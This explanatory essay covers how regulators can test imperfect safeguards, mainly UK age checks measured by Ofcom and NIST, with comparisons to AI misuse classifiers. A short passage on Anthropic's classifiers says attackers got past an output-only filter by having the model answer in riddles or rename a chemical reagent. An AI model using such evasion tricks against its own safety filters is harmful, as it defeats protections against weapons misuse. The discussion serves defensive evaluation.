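# How regulators should judge whether a probabilistic machine-learning safeguard works: lessons from age checks for AI misuse filters

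## What is being judged: safeguards that are sometimes wrong

A probabilistic safeguard is a protective system that makes decisions using statistical estimates, so some errors are certain. Examples include software that estimates a person's age from a picture of their face, and the filter that an AI company runs over conversations with its model to catch requests for help with, say, a chemical weapon. Both decide which people or messages to let through, out of a large number. Because both will make mistakes, a regulator or auditor cannot determine whether such a system is good enough just by finding one. They need to know how often the system errs, in which direction, whom the errors harm, and how easily someone can deliberately get past it.

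Regulators have recently had to work out in detail how to judge imperfect safeguards for age assurance, which means any method of establishing a person's age or age range by documents, estimation or inference. In the United Kingdom, the communications regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Since 2025, the Act has required pornography sites, and other services that allow certain kinds of harmful material, to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children away from that material. Someone has to turn the legal phrase "highly effective" into a number before anyone can test whether a check meets it.

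### From score to decision

Face-estimation software and misuse filters are both classifiers, programs trained on many examples with known answers to sort inputs into classes. The program computes a score for each new input. In facial age estimation, the score is an age in years, such as 19.4. In a misuse filter, it is typically a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the text is harmful. Somebody must then choose a threshold, the score at which the outcome changes. For example, a website might admit anyone whose estimated age is 18 or more.

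Some suppliers report the estimate, while others report only a yes or no. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance* (2025) treats this difference as important for testing. A tester who has the estimates can work out how a stricter threshold would have changed the results for the same people, but a tester who has only the yes-or-no answers would have to run the test again.

Age estimates scatter around a person's true age. The software estimates some 16-year-olds to be 19 and some 22-year-olds to be 17, so any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false accept lets through someone who should be stopped, and a false reject stops someone who should pass. Raising the threshold reduces false accepts and increases false rejects, and lowering it does the reverse. Moving the threshold doesn't make the software itself better or worse. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and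 Technology, plots this trade-off in the report cards it publishes on commercial age-estimation software. In its April 2026 card for an algorithm from the Irish company Daon, one set of curves shows the share of 16-year-olds whom the software places at or above each possible threshold, and another shows the share of 25-year-olds whom it places below.

Suppose 1,000 people try to enter a site for adults, and 200 of them are under 18. The operator can set the minimum estimated age for entry at 18 or 21.

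| Threshold | Under-18s who pass (of 200) | False accept rate | Adults stopped (of 800) | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 30 | 30 ÷ 200 = 15% | 40 | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |
| 21 | 6 | 6 ÷ 200 = 3% | 160 | 160 ÷ 800 = 20% |

The two rates should be reported separately because each has a different group as its denominator. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, would be 80% for a site that admitted everybody. It is 93% at the lower threshold (170 children stopped and 760 adults admitted) and about 83% at the higher one, even though the higher threshold stops four fifths of the children whom the lower one admits.

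At the higher threshold, the software stops 354 people, of whom 160, or 45%, are adults. That percentage also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that belong to the group the safeguard is meant to stop. In this example, the base rate is 20%. If children made up a smaller share of the crowd and the two error rates stayed the same, adults would make up a larger share of the people stopped. This problem becomes acute in AI traffic, where dangerous requests are rare.

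Operators can reduce this trade-off by adding a second check. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties*, which is for publishers of pornography, gives an illustrative case. A user whose estimated age reaches a set figure above 18, called the challenge age, goes straight in. Anyone below it must verify their age another way, called the fallback check, and the site refuses those who fail. The years between the legal age and the challenge age are the buffer. Suppose that all 354 people stopped by the challenge age of 21 in the earlier example are asked for photo ID, that 4 of the 194 children get past it, and that 16 of the 160 adults have no document or give up. The whole process now admits 10 of 200 children (5%) and turns away 16 of 800 adults (2%), which is better on both counts than the single check at 18. The drawback is that 160 adults are asked for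 a document. Ofcom therefore distinguishes the method, which is a particular technology, from the process, which is everything between a user's arrival and the final decision, and it is the process that must be highly effective.

The term "false positive" can refer to opposite errors in the technical literature. Statisticians call a case positive when it belongs to the class a system is looking for, and age checks and misuse filters look for opposite things. For NIST, a false positive is a person below the threshold age whose estimate reaches it. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) likewise uses the term for a child classed as an adult. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, labels harmful exchanges as positive, so a false positive there is harmless traffic that the filter flags. Ofcom has used both senses,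 since the glossary to its 2025 guidance defines a false positive as an adult whom the model classes as a child. Someone comparing "false positive rates" across these documents may therefore be comparing the rate at which children are accepted with the rate at which adults are rejected. "False accept" and "false reject" keep the same meaning for faces and chatbot messages because they describe whether the safeguard let a case through or blocked it.

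### How the main age checks work

Facial age estimation estimates a person's age from their facial features without identifying them. Of the 32 services Ofcom examined for its 2026 report, 91% offered it, making it the most common method. Services usually combine it with liveness detection, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera rather than, for example, a photograph of an older sibling.

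Photo ID matching, which 84% of the services offer, takes the relevant details from an uploaded passport or driving licence and compares the document's photo with an image of the user taken at the same time. The date of birth is a fact, but the face match relies on machine learning. Ofcom includes this method, along with facial estimation, among those whose output can vary.

Bank, card and mobile checks rely on another company having already established the customer's age. In an open banking check, the bank confirms, with the user's consent, that the user is over 18, without sharing the date of birth or anything else. A credit card check works because nobody under 18 can obtain a credit card in the UK. A payment processor asks the issuing bank whether the card is valid, and approval serves as evidence of age. Mobile networks put a filter for age-restricted sites on their customers' SIMs by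 default and remove it for those who prove they are adults, so a mobile check tests whether the filter is off. These three checks always give the same answer for the same input. They can still be wrong about the person at the keyboard, since a child may be using a parent's phone or card number. Ofcom expects services to confirm that the details belong to the user, for example by sending a one-time passcode.

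Email-based estimation infers age from where else an address has been used. For example, an address registered with a mortgage lender probably belongs to an adult. Digital identity services verify a person once, by any of these methods, and store the result in a reusable form such as a digital wallet. The user can then share only the fact that they are over 18. If the original check was wrong, later checks that rely on the stored result repeat the error.

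Unlike the other methods, age inference estimates a user's age from their behaviour and account data after they have joined a service, often repeatedly. Several large social media services rely on it. Ofcom does not list it among the methods capable of being highly effective, and in its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) it objects that inference becomes possible only once a child has signed up and used the service for a while.

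### What a misuse classifier does

A misuse classifier reads requests to an AI system, or the system's answers, and flags or blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's version focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier design had one classifier for the user's request and another that read only the reply, and attackers could get round the second by having the model answer in riddles or call a chemical reagent a food flavouring. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a design that reads the request first, then scores each batch of the reply in light of the request as the model writes it.

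To save computation, a small classifier screens all traffic and sends the conversations it flags, about a tenth of the total, to a larger, more accurate classifier instead of refusing them. This is much like a challenge age with a fallback check. The first stage can flag more readily because being flagged there inconveniences the user very little.

The researchers set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from the company's own red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat a safeguard with its owner's permission. They set the second stage's threshold so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. The second choice in effect sets a limit on false rejects and leaves the number of successful attacks to be measured afterwards. Ofcom's advice on challenge ages starts instead with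 false accepts, by considering how far the software might overestimate a 17-year-old's age.

Testers can check an age estimate against a person's date of birth, but no comparable record exists for whether an exchange with an AI model is harmful. Any error rate for a misuse filter therefore depends on the definition of harm as well as on the filter. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, had language models write a marking scheme for each dangerous question and then grade the answers against it. They counted an answer as harmful if it earned at least half the marks of one from an unprotected model.

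### Why regulators face the question now

Between July and December 2025, users completed over 69 million age checks at the 32 services in Ofcom's 2026 report, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. At that volume, an error rate of 1% would mean about 690,000 wrong decisions. The services (19 for pornography, nine for social media and four for dating) are not a representative sample, and the count excludes age inference, which repeatedly re-estimates the same users' ages. Ofcom thinks the UK total is likely to be materially higher.

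The same data show that a large number of checks proves little about their accuracy. On average, the services found 57.8% of those who completed a check to be adults, or above the challenge age where there was one. The share ranged from 40% for credit cards to 96% for open banking. Nobody recorded the true ages, so a low pass rate may reflect children rightly stopped, adults wrongly stopped, or who chose that method. Ofcom presented the report as early findings and drew no definitive conclusion on whether age assurance was effective.

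Regulators are already making decisions about age checks. In September Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, has met its duty to keep children from pornography. A ban on social media for under-16s is due to start in March 2027, and Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) addresses which checks could support it. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that four were listed: photo ID, bank records, digital identity and facial estimation. Facial estimation should preferably be backed by a second method because its margin of error is a few years. A safeguard that is good enough for one age limit may be useless for another. Card, mobile and email checks were left off the list because they can prove only that a user is at least 18.

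Regulators are also starting to look at AI services. Eight in ten UK children now use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

### The order of an assessment

An assessment has to begin with a claim more specific than that a check "works", such as "no more than 5% of 17-year-olds get through the whole process", so that it can be tested. Someone with the authority to set the 5% limit has to choose it. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025), an evaluation of 48 providers for the Australian government, gave accuracy data for individual vendors but left policy-makers to decide what level of accuracy was acceptable.

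The next step is to measure accuracy under controlled conditions, against known ages. The buffer must be large enough to cover the errors found. Fairness needs a separate test at the chosen threshold, because a false reject rate of 20% across all adults could be 10% in one ethnic group and 40% in another. These figures apply only if people present themselves honestly. Assessing circumvention, which means getting past a safeguard on purpose, requires testing with borrowed documents and photographs held up to the camera, and estimating how many users avoid the check altogether.

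The audit of the live service comes last, because an operator can buy well-tested software and switch on only part of it. Of the services in Ofcom's sample that used facial age estimation, just under two thirds had applied a challenge age.

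## Turning a legal duty into a claim that can be tested

The Online Safety Act gives pornography sites two duties. A site must use age checks to ensure that children are "not normally able" to encounter pornography on it, and the checks must be "of such a kind, and used in such a way" that they are highly effective at correctly determining whether a user is a child. Neither duty can be tested as written, because the Act puts no figure on "normally" or "highly". The second duty covers both the kind of check and how it is used, so a site can fail by choosing a poor kind or by running a good kind badly. Under the Act, asking users to state their own age does not count as age assurance.

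### Ofcom's four criteria

In its guidance for publishers of pornography, Ofcom breaks "highly effective" into four criteria, and the age-check process as a whole has to meet all of them. Technical accuracy is how well a method can correctly determine a user's age in laboratory tests. Robustness is how well it can do so in actual use. Reliability is how far the result is reproducible and comes from trustworthy evidence. Fairness is how far the method avoids or minimises bias and discriminatory outcomes.

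For a tester, the distinction between accuracy and robustness matters most. A supplier can photograph volunteers in good light, compare the software's age estimates with their dates of birth and report an excellent figure for technical accuracy. On a live site, the same software must handle cheap cameras, dim bedrooms and children holding up a picture of someone older. Ofcom treats these conditions as part of robustness, along with any circumvention technique that is easily accessible to children and that they might reasonably use. It expects a method that performs poorly in the laboratory to perform worse in use. Laboratory tests therefore give good reason to reject poor methods and show which others are worth testing in the field, but they cannot show that a method will work on a live site.

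Reliability also has two parts. Two scans of the same face, a minute apart, should give the same or a similar age. The evidence behind the answer must also be trustworthy, since a forged passport can produce the same wrong answer every time. Results can become less reliable after launch if the people using a check come to differ from those whose data trained it. Ofcom expects services to keep monitoring for this "model drift". It also expects them to assess fairness by comparing outcomes or error rates between groups.

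Ofcom also suggests metrics. For methods that give a yes or no, these include the true positive, false positive and false negative rates. For methods that estimate an age, they include the standard deviation, the mean absolute percentage error (the average size of the error as a percentage of true age) and the cumulative score (the share of estimates within a set number of years of the true age). Ofcom sets no required level for any of them, so in effect each provider sets its own pass mark. Providers should be satisfied that the results show the method can tell whether a user is a child, and should record how they reached that view.

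Some of the guidance is testable without a number. Ofcom lists examples of likely breaches, and a tester could check several of them in an afternoon:

- pornography is visible before the user has completed the check;
- the face scan accepts a still image of an adult;
- the site has no way of confirming that a card or phone number belongs to the user;
- the site recommends a VPN, software that can disguise a user's location, as a way round the check.

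Other examples are harder to apply. A site is likely to be in breach if it sets its challenge age so low that "a material number of children" pass, but Ofcom does not define a material number.

The same gap affects Ofcom's list of acceptable methods. In its January 2025 *Age Assurance and Children's Access Statement*, Ofcom stressed that no form of age assurance is inherently highly effective, because the result depends on how a provider implements it. It still had to decide which methods could reach the standard, and it added email-based estimation after concluding that the method could achieve high technical accuracy. The evidence came from the Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), the industry's trade body, and from Verifymy, which, according to Biometric Update's *Ofcom publishes highly anticipated age assurance statement*, developed the method. Ofcom may well be right about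 email checks, but without a stated level of accuracy, outsiders cannot tell how good the evidence had to be.

### Other legal tests and the technical standards

Since December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. The regulator looks at what the platform did and whether it should have done more, so a platform could pass while many children still held accounts. The UK phrase "highly effective" instead describes how well the check works. According to Slaughter and May's *UK to ban social media for under 16s*, UK ministers have promised to learn from Australia by introducing "more highly effective age assurance measures" for their own ban.

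The two tests are more alike in practice than their wording suggests. Much of what Ofcom asks for under its four criteria also consists of steps, such as commissioning tests, keeping records and correcting faults. Neither country's legal test contains a percentage.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms accessible to minors to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission tells platforms to assess age checks for accuracy, reliability, robustness, non-intrusiveness and non-discrimination. This list has one more criterion than Ofcom's, and it uses some of the same words differently. The Commission uses "reliability" mainly for how a method works in real-world circumstances and "robustness" for how hard it is to circumvent, whereas Ofcom puts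 both under robustness. A supplier's statement that its product is "reliable" therefore means different things to the two regulators.

The Commission's guidelines do not set a pass mark either. They control quality largely through the type of method they recommend. For pornography, this is generally age verification instead of age estimation, whereas Ofcom accepts both.

Two technical standards also cover age assurance. ISO/IEC 27566-1, from the main international standards bodies, describes the characteristics an age assurance system should have but leaves the required level of performance to whoever applies it. IEEE 2089.1, from the engineering association IEEE, appears to go further, since the AVPA has urged Ofcom to use its "clear statistical benchmarks", as Biometric Update reported. The Australian government's trial tested products against both standards, according to Squire Patton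 Boggs' *New Report Tests Digital Age Checks in Australia*.

In the UK, Ofcom accepts that certification against a standard may help a provider show that it has considered the four criteria, but does not treat it as automatic compliance. A site could therefore meet an IEEE benchmark and still be in breach.

### The dispute over a pass mark

In *Age checks to protect children online*, Ofcom decided against introducing a numerical threshold, such as "99% accuracy", "at this stage". It added that thresholds might complement the four criteria in future, depending on progress in testing methods, industry standards and independent research.

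In its response to Ofcom's 2024 consultation, the AVPA, which represents companies that sell age checks, complained that the regulator had defined "highly effective" too vaguely. It proposed that certified systems be expected to keep more than 95% of under-18s, and more than 99% of under-16s, away from the most harmful category of content, which includes pornography. Biometric Update's *‘Highly effective age assurance’ poorly defined in Ofcom consult, says AVPA* reports that the AVPA predicted "a race to the bottom" without a figure. The AVPA expected less scrupulous platforms to record that, in their opinion, stopping 70% of children was highly effective, and thought Ofcom might struggle to prove otherwise in court.

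The AVPA also suggested a lower grade, perhaps called "Broadly Effective Age Assurance", for enforcing the minimum age of 13 on social media. Strict verification is impractical at that age because there are fewer records to check against. With graded levels, a regulator could ask for a weaker check rather than none where a strong one is not feasible.

The AVPA's members have a commercial interest in demanding rules, but others make the same complaint. The law firm Bristows warned in *Big changes for little surfers* that without thresholds, service providers may struggle to be confident that they comply, and that many will rely on their suppliers' guarantees. A common measure would also help sites choose a supplier. At present, one supplier can report its mean absolute percentage error and another its false positive rate, and a site cannot rank them from those figures.

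One objection to a numerical threshold is that methods fail in different ways. A credit card check would score close to 100% in a laboratory where every volunteer used their own card, but a child could pass it with a parent's card. Facial estimation makes mistakes even when users are honest. A single threshold for laboratory accuracy would therefore favour cards without showing that they keep more children out. This is a good argument against a laboratory threshold, but a weaker one against a limit on how many children get through the whole process, which is closer to what the AVPA proposed.

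Numerical thresholds also go out of date. Ofcom expects age-check technology and the ways of testing it to improve, and it asks providers to review the accuracy of their checks periodically. A threshold based on the software of 2025 could soon be too easy to meet. A fixed review date would solve much of this problem, but the regulator would have to justify the figure again each time.

A harder problem is that firms will try to improve their scores, most simply by choosing easier test subjects. Suppose that a system lets through 0.5% of children under 16 and 20% of those aged 16 or 17. In a test with 800 younger and 200 older children, it lets through 4 + 40 = 44 of the 1,000, or 4.4%, and meets both of the AVPA's limits. With 400 younger and 600 older children, the same system lets through 2 + 120 = 122, or 12.2%, and fails badly.

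Biometric Update's *UK tech secretary asks Ofcom to clarify what ‘highly effective age assurance’* compared age checks with tyres and chairs, whose standards include load ratings, and argued that age assurance should be defined just as exactly. But a load rating is meaningful only because the standard also specifies how to test the chair, and a percentage for age checks would need a specified test method too.

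Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, has argued against prescribing methods. In October 2026, she told the BBC that countries with strict rules for pornography sites had found that the rules did not work, and that platforms should put in place what they think works for them, as Stanciuc reported. Her argument is compatible with a numerical limit, because a site could choose its own checks and still have to show that few children get past them.

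The UK government returned to the question in June 2026, when the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote to Ofcom asking for a rapid assessment of what highly effective age assurance "looks like" for establishing whether someone is over 16 (Kendall, *June progress statement*, 2026). Biometric Update read this as a request to be more specific, but noted that Kendall did not mention benchmarks or certification. The letter put more emphasis on privacy and on not excluding people who are old enough but have no passport or driving licence.

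A day later, Ofcom in turn asked the government for clarity. In *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott*, Griffiths (2026) urged ministers to make the regulations for the ban "as clear and specific as possible", including about which services they cover. Griffiths wrote that the first year of the Online Safety Act had shown that clear law helps both compliance and enforcement. The AVPA had made much the same case to Ofcom about accuracy. According to Jackson (2026), in *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s*, Ofcom's October assessment described the four methods on its list as "currently capable of being highly effective".

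The case for a numerical standard is stronger when the standard limits how many children get through and specifies the test, because a bare accuracy percentage is too easy to meet without protecting anyone.

### A template for a testable claim

A testable claim has to state who must be stopped, from doing what, at what error rate, under what conditions and with what confidence. The table gives an example of each part for a pornography site. The figures are illustrative because Ofcom has not set any.

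| Part of the claim | Example for a pornography site |
|---|---|
| Who is to be stopped | 17-year-olds in the UK, with separate claims for younger ages |
| From what | Seeing any pornography on the site, including previews, by any route through its age checks |
| Error rate | No more than 5% get in, counting each child once, however many times they try |
| Conditions | The same checks as on the live site, on the children's own phones and in ordinary lighting; they may use a still photo or a relative's card or ID |
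| Confidence | 95% |

Seventeen-year-olds are the hardest children to tell from adults by their faces. Testing them separately prevents a supplier from improving the result by adding ten-year-olds to the sample.

The error rate is calculated per child because a per-attempt rate could hide a serious weakness. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a child who tried ten times would have a 40% chance of getting in (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The real figure would probably be lower because repeated scans of one face tend to err in the same direction. A test that lets children retry would measure it directly.

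The confidence level determines how many children the testers need. If 59 try and none gets in, the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, because a system with a rate of 5% would stop all 59 less than one time in twenty (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). If one child gets in, the testers need a sample of 93 to support the same claim. If only 20 children try and none gets in, the result would be compatible with a true rate of almost 14%. These calculations assume that the volunteers resemble the children who would really try to enter. Testers should not show the volunteers pornography, so they would put a blank page behind the checks.

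A site could meet this claim by refusing everybody, so it needs a second claim about adults, for example that it turns away no more than 2% of those who try to enter. Ofcom's four criteria do not directly cover adults' access, but under its separate principles providers should avoid unduly preventing adults from reaching legal content.

The words "by any route" also need care when another company carries out part of the check. Burt (2026) reported in *Aylo’s device-level age checks may not meet ‘highly-effective’ bar* that Ofcom's investigation of Aylo concerns device-level age checks. Ofcom lets sites rely on such checks, but holds the sites responsible for making sure that both the original check and the transfer of its result are highly effective. Testers would therefore have to start with how the device established the user's age, and include phones that an adult set up and then gave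 to a child.

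## Measuring accuracy and choosing a pass mark

To test a claim such as "no more than 5% of 17-year-olds get in", an assessor needs to know what share of 17-year-olds the check accepts. The main summary figure for facial age estimation is instead the average size of the software's errors, in years. Software can have a low average error and still accept many 17-year-olds.

### What each measure leaves out

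The mean absolute error is the average gap between people's estimated and true ages, regardless of whether each estimate is too high or too low. If the software estimates the ages of people who are 17, 20 and 30 as 19, 19 and 33, the errors are 2, 1 and 3 years, and the mean absolute error is 2 years.

This calculation does not show whether the estimates were too high or too low, and the average can hide a few very large errors. Suppose three programs each estimate the ages of the same hundred 17-year-olds.

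| Program | Estimates | Mean absolute error | Pass at 18 | Pass at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 19 | 2 years | 100 | 0 |
| B | All 15 | 2 years | 0 | 0 |
| C | 90 at 16, 10 at 28 | (90 × 1 + 10 × 11) ÷ 100 = 2 years | 10 | 10 |

With a threshold of 18, program A admits every child and program B admits none. With a threshold of 25, A is as safe as B, and C is the worst of the three, even though its estimates are off by only a year for nine children in ten.

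*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), the first report from NIST's current tests of age-estimation software, concluded that mean absolute error is unsuitable for judging age checks because it does not count large overestimates. In the results as updated in August 2025, programs from the Czech Technical University in Prague and the British company Yoti had nearly the same mean absolute error for people aged 18 to 24 (3.2 and 3.3 years) on the same set of photographs. Yet the Czech program put 14.8% of 17-year-olds at 25 or older, compared with 6.7% for Yoti's. A program from Neurotechnology had a smaller mean absolute error than an older Yoti program (3.7 years against 4.1) but put three times as many 17-year-olds at 25 or older (35.3% against 11.0%). Choosing by mean absolute error would have meant picking the worse program for age checks both times,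 although the comparison is not exact because NIST measured those errors on slightly older people.

A false accept rate means little unless the tester also gives the children's true age and the threshold. In its report card on a Cognitec program, NIST (2026) writes the rate as FPR(x, y), the share of x-year-olds whom the software estimates to be y or older. Hanaoka and colleagues found that one program from the US company ROC put 2.0% of 14-year-olds, 3.7% of 15-year-olds, 6.3% of 16-year-olds and 10.3% of 17-year-olds at 25 or older. A supplier that tested equal numbers of children at each of these four ages could truthfully report a false accept rate of 5.6% for "under-18s", about half the rate for 17-year-olds.

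False reject rates depend just as much on the ages of the adults tested. NIST averages them across ages 18 to 71, giving each age equal weight. Seven of those 54 ages are below 25, so with a threshold of 25, software that estimated every age correctly would stop 7 ÷ 54, or 13%, of adults. All six programs in the 2024 report stopped fewer, between 8.2% and 12.2%, which is possible only if they mistook some people aged 18 to 24 for 25 or older. The same tendency to overestimate lets 17-year-olds through, so an assessor should not treat a low false reject rate as a good result without also checking the false accept rate.

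The last measure is failure to process, the share of images for which the software gives no estimate. Accuracy figures cover only the images that the software did process, so a program can improve its score by declining difficult photographs. Most programs in NIST's tests failed on almost none, but one from Jumio failed on 4.3% of border-crossing photographs of 18-to-24-year-olds, compared with 0.2% of better photographs taken in immigration offices. A live site still has to check the people whose images fail. If 1,000 adults try to enter, and the software fails on 43 and wrongly stops 5% of the other 957, about 91 adults need another check. That is 9.1% of the adults who tried to enter, although the supplier could report a rate of 5%.

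A failure rate near zero does not prove quality because, as Hanaoka and colleagues point out, a neural network will produce an output for any array of pixels.

### How NIST tests the software

NIST opened its current evaluation to developers in September 2023, and it remains open. Developers can submit prototype programs free of charge, and these may not be available as finished products. NIST tests the programs without examining how they work. It uses photographs that it holds itself, so a developer cannot improve its result by choosing easy faces. The roughly 11 million photographs come from four sets of US government records.

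| Image set | How officials took the photographs | Photographs | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | At US consular offices in Mexico; a few are photographs of prints | 6,249,294 | 5,738,091 |
| Mugshot | After arrest, with standard equipment | 1,482,667 | 1,482,667 |
| Application | At interviews in US immigration offices, with dedicated lighting and no glasses | 1,054,704 | 802,332 |
| Border | With an inexpensive webcam, often at an angle or in poor light | 2,715,230 | 632,520 |

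The mugshot records give only a year of birth, so the "true" age can be wrong by up to a year. This error matters little when testers compare average errors across adults, but it could lead them to count a 17-year-old as 18. A test of a legal age limit needs the full date of birth, which the other three sets have.

The most relevant part for age limits is the "Challenge 25" test, which uses a challenge age of 25. The headline false accept rate is the share of 17-year-olds in the application photographs whom the software estimates to be 25 or older. A child counts as a false accept only if the software overestimates their age by at least seven years, so a site with a lower challenge age should expect a higher false accept rate from the same software.

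NIST calculates the rate separately for 12 groups, divided by sex and region of birth, and takes a simple average. This keeps the largest group from dominating the result, but the average does not reflect the population of any particular country. A regulator could reweight the 12 rates to match its own country's population.

NIST also let developers submit a separate program that gives only a yes or no, and found no sign that it would do better than comparing an estimate with a threshold. The evidence is thin because five of the six developers in the first round reused their age estimators, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining facial age estimation*. Still, nothing in the results suggests that a regulator would reduce accuracy by requiring suppliers to disclose their estimates to testers.

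The evaluation covers only how the software responds to stored photographs. It leaves out disguises, make-up, attempts to deceive the camera, and sessions in which a user can try again. NIST also sets no minimum accuracy, on the grounds that different uses have different requirements, so a supplier can say that NIST has tested its software but not that the software passed.

### Results since 2014

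NIST first tested age estimation in 2014, and for the 2024 report it ran the new programs on the same visa photographs. The lowest mean absolute error had fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1, but the best new program came closer to the true age than the best old one on only 61% of the photographs.

The Challenge 25 results show faster progress. In May 2024, the false accept rate for 17-year-olds ranged from 4.7% for Incode's program to 35.3% for Neurotechnology's. By October 2024, the lowest rate was 2.4%, plus or minus 1.1 percentage points, for Idemia's program, according to Biometric Update. In August 2025, the lowest was 1.9%, also for Idemia. In May 2026, Dermalog's program reached 1.7%, plus or minus 1.0 points, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

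The best software let through about a third as many 17-year-olds in 2026 as in 2024, but most of that improvement came in the first few months. The change from 2.4% to 1.7% is smaller than the margin of error on either figure. All the programs are tested on the same photographs, so comparisons between them are somewhat more reliable than those margins suggest. But the lowest of several dozen measured rates is probably partly due to luck, and the best program would likely score slightly worse on new photographs.

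The other programs matter more to a regulator than the best one, because sites do not have to buy the best. The August 2025 results cover 33 programs, including several versions from the same developers. Their false accept rates at age 17 ranged from 1.9% to 52.2%, with a median of 7.8%, and only eight programs were below 5%. A site that "uses facial age estimation" could therefore be stopping nearly every 17-year-old or letting about half of them through, so an assessor needs the name and version of the program.

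These results also date quickly. According to Rijo, NIST refreshed them again on 29 July 2026, so anyone relying on the May figure should check the current tables. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026), written after the July refresh, reports that rankings change with the weight given to each age, the make-up of the population, image resolution and the threshold.

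### From office photographs to phone selfies

The headline rates come from application photographs, which officials take with even lighting and a plain background. On a live site, the software has to process images from cheap cameras and dimly lit rooms.

NIST's border photographs, taken quickly with cheap webcams, give some idea of the effect. In May 2024, the lowest false accept rate for 17-year-olds was 13.0% on border photographs, compared with 4.7% on application photographs, according to Biometric Update. The programs also ranked differently on the two sets. Unissey's program was the best of the six on border photographs but the second worst on application photographs, with a rate of 19.1%. Dermalog's program then had a rate of 13.4% on application photographs but 33.0% on border photographs, the worst of the six. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec,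 Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* reported that a later Idemia program led on both sets, so a good laboratory result can evidently survive a change of camera, but an assessor cannot assume that it will.

Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, has argued that NIST's mugshots are the closest match to phone selfies. Biometric Update reported that Yoti's newest program had a mean absolute error of 1.71 years on sharp mugshots of white men aged 18 to 30. Tombs may be right about the image quality, but an average error for one group of adults does not show how many 17-year-olds would pass.

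A laboratory test may make software look worse than it is. A phone app can ask users to move into better light or take off a hat before estimating their age, which is impossible with NIST's stored photographs. But testing only one photograph per person can make the check look safer than it is, because a user at home may be able to try again. Hanaoka and colleagues ran six programs on a one-minute phone video of a colleague, and the estimates rose and fell as he talked, smiled, frowned and took off his glasses. They also used 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000 in almost the same pose. Estimates varied considerably from one day to the next, and all six programs overestimated Kalina's age, typically by about five years.

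The two experiments point to different risks. A child who keeps trying has more chances to pass if age estimates vary between photographs, whereas a child whose age is consistently overestimated will pass nearly every time. Testers cannot distinguish these risks with one photograph per child, but they could do so by photographing volunteers in a laboratory and then asking them to complete the check several times at home on their own phones. The difference between the two sets of results would also show how much to adjust a supplier's laboratory figure.

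### Age limits of 13 and 16

Most of NIST's published work on age limits concerns adults buying restricted goods, but social media rules use lower age limits. The Australian government's trial of 48 providers, which published accuracy data for each vendor, looked at checks with minimum ages of 13 and 16. With the minimum set at 13, the checks wrongly rejected 22% of 13-year-olds.

Errors are bound to be common among people who have only just reached the age limit, so wrongly rejecting 22% of 13-year-olds is not as poor a result as it sounds. Thirteen-year-olds are on average about 13½, so an underestimate of six months is enough to reject a typical one. If a program's errors followed a bell curve centred on the true age, with a mean absolute error of one year, a threshold of exactly 13 would reject about 35% of 13-year-olds. A rate of 22% would require either a mean absolute error of about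 six months or a tendency to overestimate. Six months looks optimistic for estimates from faces, because mean absolute errors for ages 13 to 16 ranged from 2.5 to 5.2 years in NIST's first results. A program that tended to overestimate would reject fewer 13-year-olds but let in more 12-year-olds, so the 22% figure is useful only alongside the false accept rate at age 12.

A limit of 16 has the same difficulty with 15- and 16-year-olds. Rijo reports that Ofcom considers current methods reasonably good at telling adults from under-18s but thinks far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. Ofcom also describes facial estimation as less accurate at younger ages. NIST found smaller errors in children than in adults on its Mexican visa photographs, where the most accurate program was out by about four months for babies under one and by 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. Ofcom's description is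 hard to compare with NIST's result, because a result for babies is weak evidence about teenagers, and because an error of two years matters more when the groups being separated are only two years apart.

Fallback checks are also weaker at these ages. An adult whom the software wrongly stops can usually show a driving licence, but few 13-year-olds have one. If policy-makers set a limit on false accepts at 13 or 16, more of the false rejects are therefore likely to become final refusals.

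### How many people to test

A small sample can make a poor system look accurate. Suppose a check stops all 300 of the 17-year-olds who try it. A system that accepts 1% of 17-year-olds would still stop 300 in a row with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the test shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free tests. To support a claim of less than 0.1%, the system would have to stop about 3,000 17-year-olds in a row.

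NIST's tables show how a reported error rate of zero can mislead. In the August 2025 results for 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe, eight programs have a false accept rate of "0.000 ± 0.000". Simple formulas for a margin of error use the observed error rate, so they give a margin of zero when there are no errors. The other low rates in the same column rise in steps of about 0.0028, which suggests that the group has around 360 photographs. If so, the true rate for any of the eight programs could be as high as 3 ÷ 360, or about 0.8%.

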